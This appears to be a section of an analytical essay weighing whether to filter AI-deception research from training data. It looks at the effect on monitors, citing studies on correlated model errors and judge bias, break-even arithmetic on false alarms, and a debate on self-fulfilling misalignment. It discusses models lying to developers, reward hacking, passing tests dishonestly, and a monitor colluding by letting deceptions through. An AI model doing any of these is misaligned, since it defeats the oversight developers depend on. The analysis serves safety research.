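There is fairly good evidence that language models make the same mistakes, although it comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for other factors, agreement on this second set was about seven percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about eight points higher when they had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they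 came from different companies.

A model judging answers without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. The judges also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong. A monitor is usually weaker than the model it watches, so underrating might be the more common error, and it would produce false alarms.

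Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated similarity from accuracy more carefully. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. A standard correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so if the two models actually agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give to each option. They then had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance,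 marked 71% of its smaller relative's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

These results only partly apply to deception. A judge that passes a wrong answer has mistaken it for a correct one, whereas a policy model that lies about a backup has the information that the backup didn't run, and the monitor can read the log. Shared errors seem more of a threat when the monitor has to recognise a tactic or guess at a motive. The two groups also compared existing models, which differ in more than their training text, so nobody knows how much of the similarity comes from a shared corpus.

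### The price of suspicion

A developer whose monitor has become less accurate can bring the miss rate back down by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm, but people then have to read more false alarms. For example, the filtered monitor misses 30% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If its scores for honest and deceptive behavior follow bell curves of equal width, bringing the miss rate back to 20% would raise the false-positive rate to about 2.2%. Over a million tasks, that is roughly 12,000 extra false alarms.

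If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, the extra work comes to about 2,000 hours. In the case where a filtered policy model makes 3,100 attempts and half of the unflagged ones succeed, the lower threshold would stop 155 more of them. That is about 13 hours of reading for each deception stopped, which would be little work to stop a hidden backdoor but a lot to stop an overstated progress report. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones, so the actual hours per deception stopped could be higher.

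### Removing the research on catching AI

People argued about these trade-offs online before anyone had run the experiments. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 blog post, argues that a misaligned model would need to know several things to deceive its developers: that it is an AI in training, how training works, how testing differs from real use, what its overseers look for, and that they may be able to read its internal activations. The author thinks a model could piece much of this together from the internet but almost certainly couldn't work it out from nothing. The post therefore proposes removing machine-learning papers and the main alignment research forums, which the author guesses hold about 80% of the relevant material.

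In the formula, this would mainly lower *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The author also considers the objection that AI systems that help with alignment research need to know the research. He or she suggests pretraining models without it, checking them with whatever tools are available, and using the withheld papers to fine-tune only those that seem safe. The most sensitive material, such as exact test procedures, would be withheld even from those models.

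A monitor could be one of the helpers, which would put the developer in the third row of the table without a second pretraining run. The weak point is the check in the middle, since a developer who could reliably tell which models were safe would have less need for a monitor. The author also suggests that if filtering reduced general ability too much, developers might add plausible but subtly wrong alignment research to the training data to mislead a scheming model. This would be risky if the monitor and the monitored model shared a corpus, because the same text would mislead the monitor.

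A reader of the post objected that removing whole websites was too crude, and suggested having GPT-4 look for narrow topics such as how developers will test AIs for deception. The author agreed that the filter could be more targeted. A narrow filter also looks better on the break-even calculation, because knowing about a particular test helps a policy model pass it dishonestly, while a monitor rarely needs that knowledge and can get it from its prompt when it does.

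### Rewriting deception out of the corpus

In *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, Clarke (2024) proposed a broader approach in which a language model would score every text in the corpus for undesirable behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. Developers would delete the highest-scoring texts and have the model rewrite those in the middle. Clarke wrote the proposal as a course project and didn't train any models on the result. He estimated that scoring and rewriting would add about 4.3% to the cost of training a model like GPT-3.

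He also conceded that a model trained on such a corpus might become less effective at detecting deception in text. He thought only experiments could show whether the gain in safety would outweigh that loss.

Rewriting deceptive text could harm a monitor more than deleting it. In Clarke's example, the model revises deceptive text to promote honesty and transparency. Suppose it turns a letter from a fake investment adviser into one from a real adviser, but keeps the promise of high returns and the request to act by Friday. A monitor would then learn that such letters are usually genuine. The rewrites that Maini and colleagues used avoid this problem because they keep the harmful material and explain what is wrong with it.

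### Does the overseer need to know how AIs fail?

The most direct argument about monitors came in response to an essay by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he warned that self-fulfilling misalignment might already be affecting AI models. He called for small experiments first, and for large-scale remedies if the experiments confirmed the effect.

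The commenter Raemon replied that one of the main things he wanted from a slightly superhuman AI was help in aligning far more capable ones, and he didn't see how it could do that without engaging directly with the ways AIs fail. Another commenter, Knight Lee, agreed that filtering out stories about unfriendly AI would reduce this ability, and suggested adding comments to them in which a good AI points out that the outcome isn't certain and describes a better action. Raemon did think ignorance might be justified if people used AI only for science, for instance to enhance human minds so that people could solve alignment themselves. In that case, he would probably filter out much more than those stories.

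A third commenter, David James, asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception even if developers removed every kind of deception from the training data. Turner replied that this missed his point. He accepts that a capable model will learn that deception exists. He worries that training on text that describes AI as deceptive makes the model more inclined to deceive, and he suspects that inferring the idea itself wouldn't have the same effect.

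The two sides are discussing different factors in the formula. James's question is about skill, and *s* would partly or fully recover if the model rediscovered deception. Turner is concerned with *a*, which could stay lower even after that. His answer is reasonable, and results from Tice and colleagues later gave it some support. But it doesn't answer Raemon, because a well-disposed model can still fail to recognise another model's scheme. Turner's argument is a reason to filter the policy model's training data, but it applies to the monitor's data only if the monitor might itself turn against its developers.

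There was also disagreement about how far *a* would fall. Turner's essay cites an analysis that traced a model's stated wish to keep running to a script about HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second most influential text was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake, with no AI in it. So a model could learn about self-preservation from ordinary fiction, which developers are unlikely to remove. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself describes the effect as still "pretty hypothetical".

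AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* goes further, arguing that pretraining is a minority influence on how aligned a model ends up and that post-training matters much more. Its example is Claude 4, which was presumably trained on plenty of science fiction but mostly behaved like the honest assistant it had been trained to be. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models shrinks in post-training, which fits this view, and a smaller reduction in deception attempts can make up for less of a loss in the monitor's ability to catch them. If experiments did show that self-fulfilling misalignment was important, AI Futures Project would rather companies clean their training data than people stop writing about misaligned AI.

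### Ignorance as a cause of misalignment

Some critics argue that filtering could eventually raise *a*. Models learn much of what people consider good or bad AI behaviour from AI discourse. For example, a model that has never read about reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task) may try it less often at first. But training rewards are imperfect, so the model will probably discover reward hacking eventually and be rewarded for it. A model that has read about reward hacking could recognise this as a familiar flaw in its training, while one that hasn't might draw a worse lesson about what kind of agent it is, or fail to correct itself.

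This argument is plausible, but no one has tested it directly. The closest experiment is Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning on bad advice, which found no sign that ignorance protects a model and no clear evidence that it makes matters worse.

One of that study's authors has said that the team doesn't expect to recommend filtering out AI discourse, because models would understand AI much less well and so be worse at helping with alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public on the risks. For some cases, the paper suggests combining selective filtering with added examples of AI behaving well and better context for existing discussion of misalignment.

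The first part of that hybrid passes the break-even calculation by a wide margin. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to an unfiltered corpus lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. If attempts at deception fell in the same proportion, the monitor's miss rate could rise from 20% to nearly 100% before it cancelled the gain, and there is less reason to expect a rise because nothing is removed from the corpus. The main risk is that a monitor trained on many accounts of AIs choosing well might become too trusting. But those accounts might also help it recognise a bad option elsewhere, if they spell the option out before the AI rejects it. Researchers could test both possibilities by using the released models as monitors.

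### Separate corpora

A developer who still wants to filter the policy model could train the monitor on different text. A full second pretraining run would double the largest cost in development, but the monitor doesn't have to be as large as the policy model. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. A monitor with a tenth of the parameters would therefore cost a tenth as much to train on the same text, and a hundredth as much if the developer also cut the text to a tenth. For Tice and colleagues' models, where one run cost about $35,000, that would be $3,500 or $350. The smaller figure is 1% of the original run, well below the 4.3% that Clarke allowed for the filtering itself. But a model this much smaller would be a weaker monitor for reasons unrelated to deception, and could easily miss more than a large filtered one.

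There are cheaper ways to get a large monitor that has read the missing text.

| Source of the monitor | Extra cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Second pretraining run at full size | About as much as the first | Hard to justify unless the filter is broad |
| Older unfiltered model | Almost none | Falls further behind each new policy model |
| Copy of the filtered model, trained further on the removed text | Probably a small share of pretraining | May recover only the kinds of deception in that text |
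| Another company's model | Fees for use | Outsiders see the transcripts, and the developer can't check the corpus |

The third option looks the most practical on present evidence, because models regained other withheld skills with little training. The fourth offers the most variety, but less than it appears to. Kim and colleagues found that errors are strongly correlated between models from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable.

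Using an unfiltered monitor has a cost of its own if reading about scheming AI makes the monitor more likely to scheme. Suppose it deliberately lets through a share *q* of deceptive cases and misses 20% of the rest. Its total miss rate is

q + (1 − q) × 20%,

which reaches 30% when *q* is 12.5%. So the unfiltered monitor would have to cover for the policy model in one case out of eight before a completely loyal filtered monitor that misses 30% became the better choice. That would be a lot of collusion for a model that only reads a transcript and returns a score. Developers can also test for it by giving the monitor known deceptions, provided that it can't tell them from real ones.

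Knowledge could also leak from the monitor to the policy model. If a developer shows the policy model why the monitor flagged a transcript and asks it to try again, the explanation may describe the very tactic that the filter removed. Training on the monitor's scores could have a similar effect. In 180 runs, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when they differed more from the weaker ones. That is useful in ordinary training, but here it could undo a difference the developer created on purpose. To preserve that difference, the developer would have to withhold the monitor's explanations from the policy model and be careful about using the monitor's scores as rewards.

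Whether the monitor needs its own training text depends on the filter. If a developer removes only documents about its own tests and monitoring methods, the policy model and the monitor can share a corpus, and the developer can put the few missing facts the monitor needs in its prompt. If the filter also removed accounts of fraud, exposés and most writing about misaligned AI, far more would be missing than a prompt can hold, and the monitor should have its own training text.
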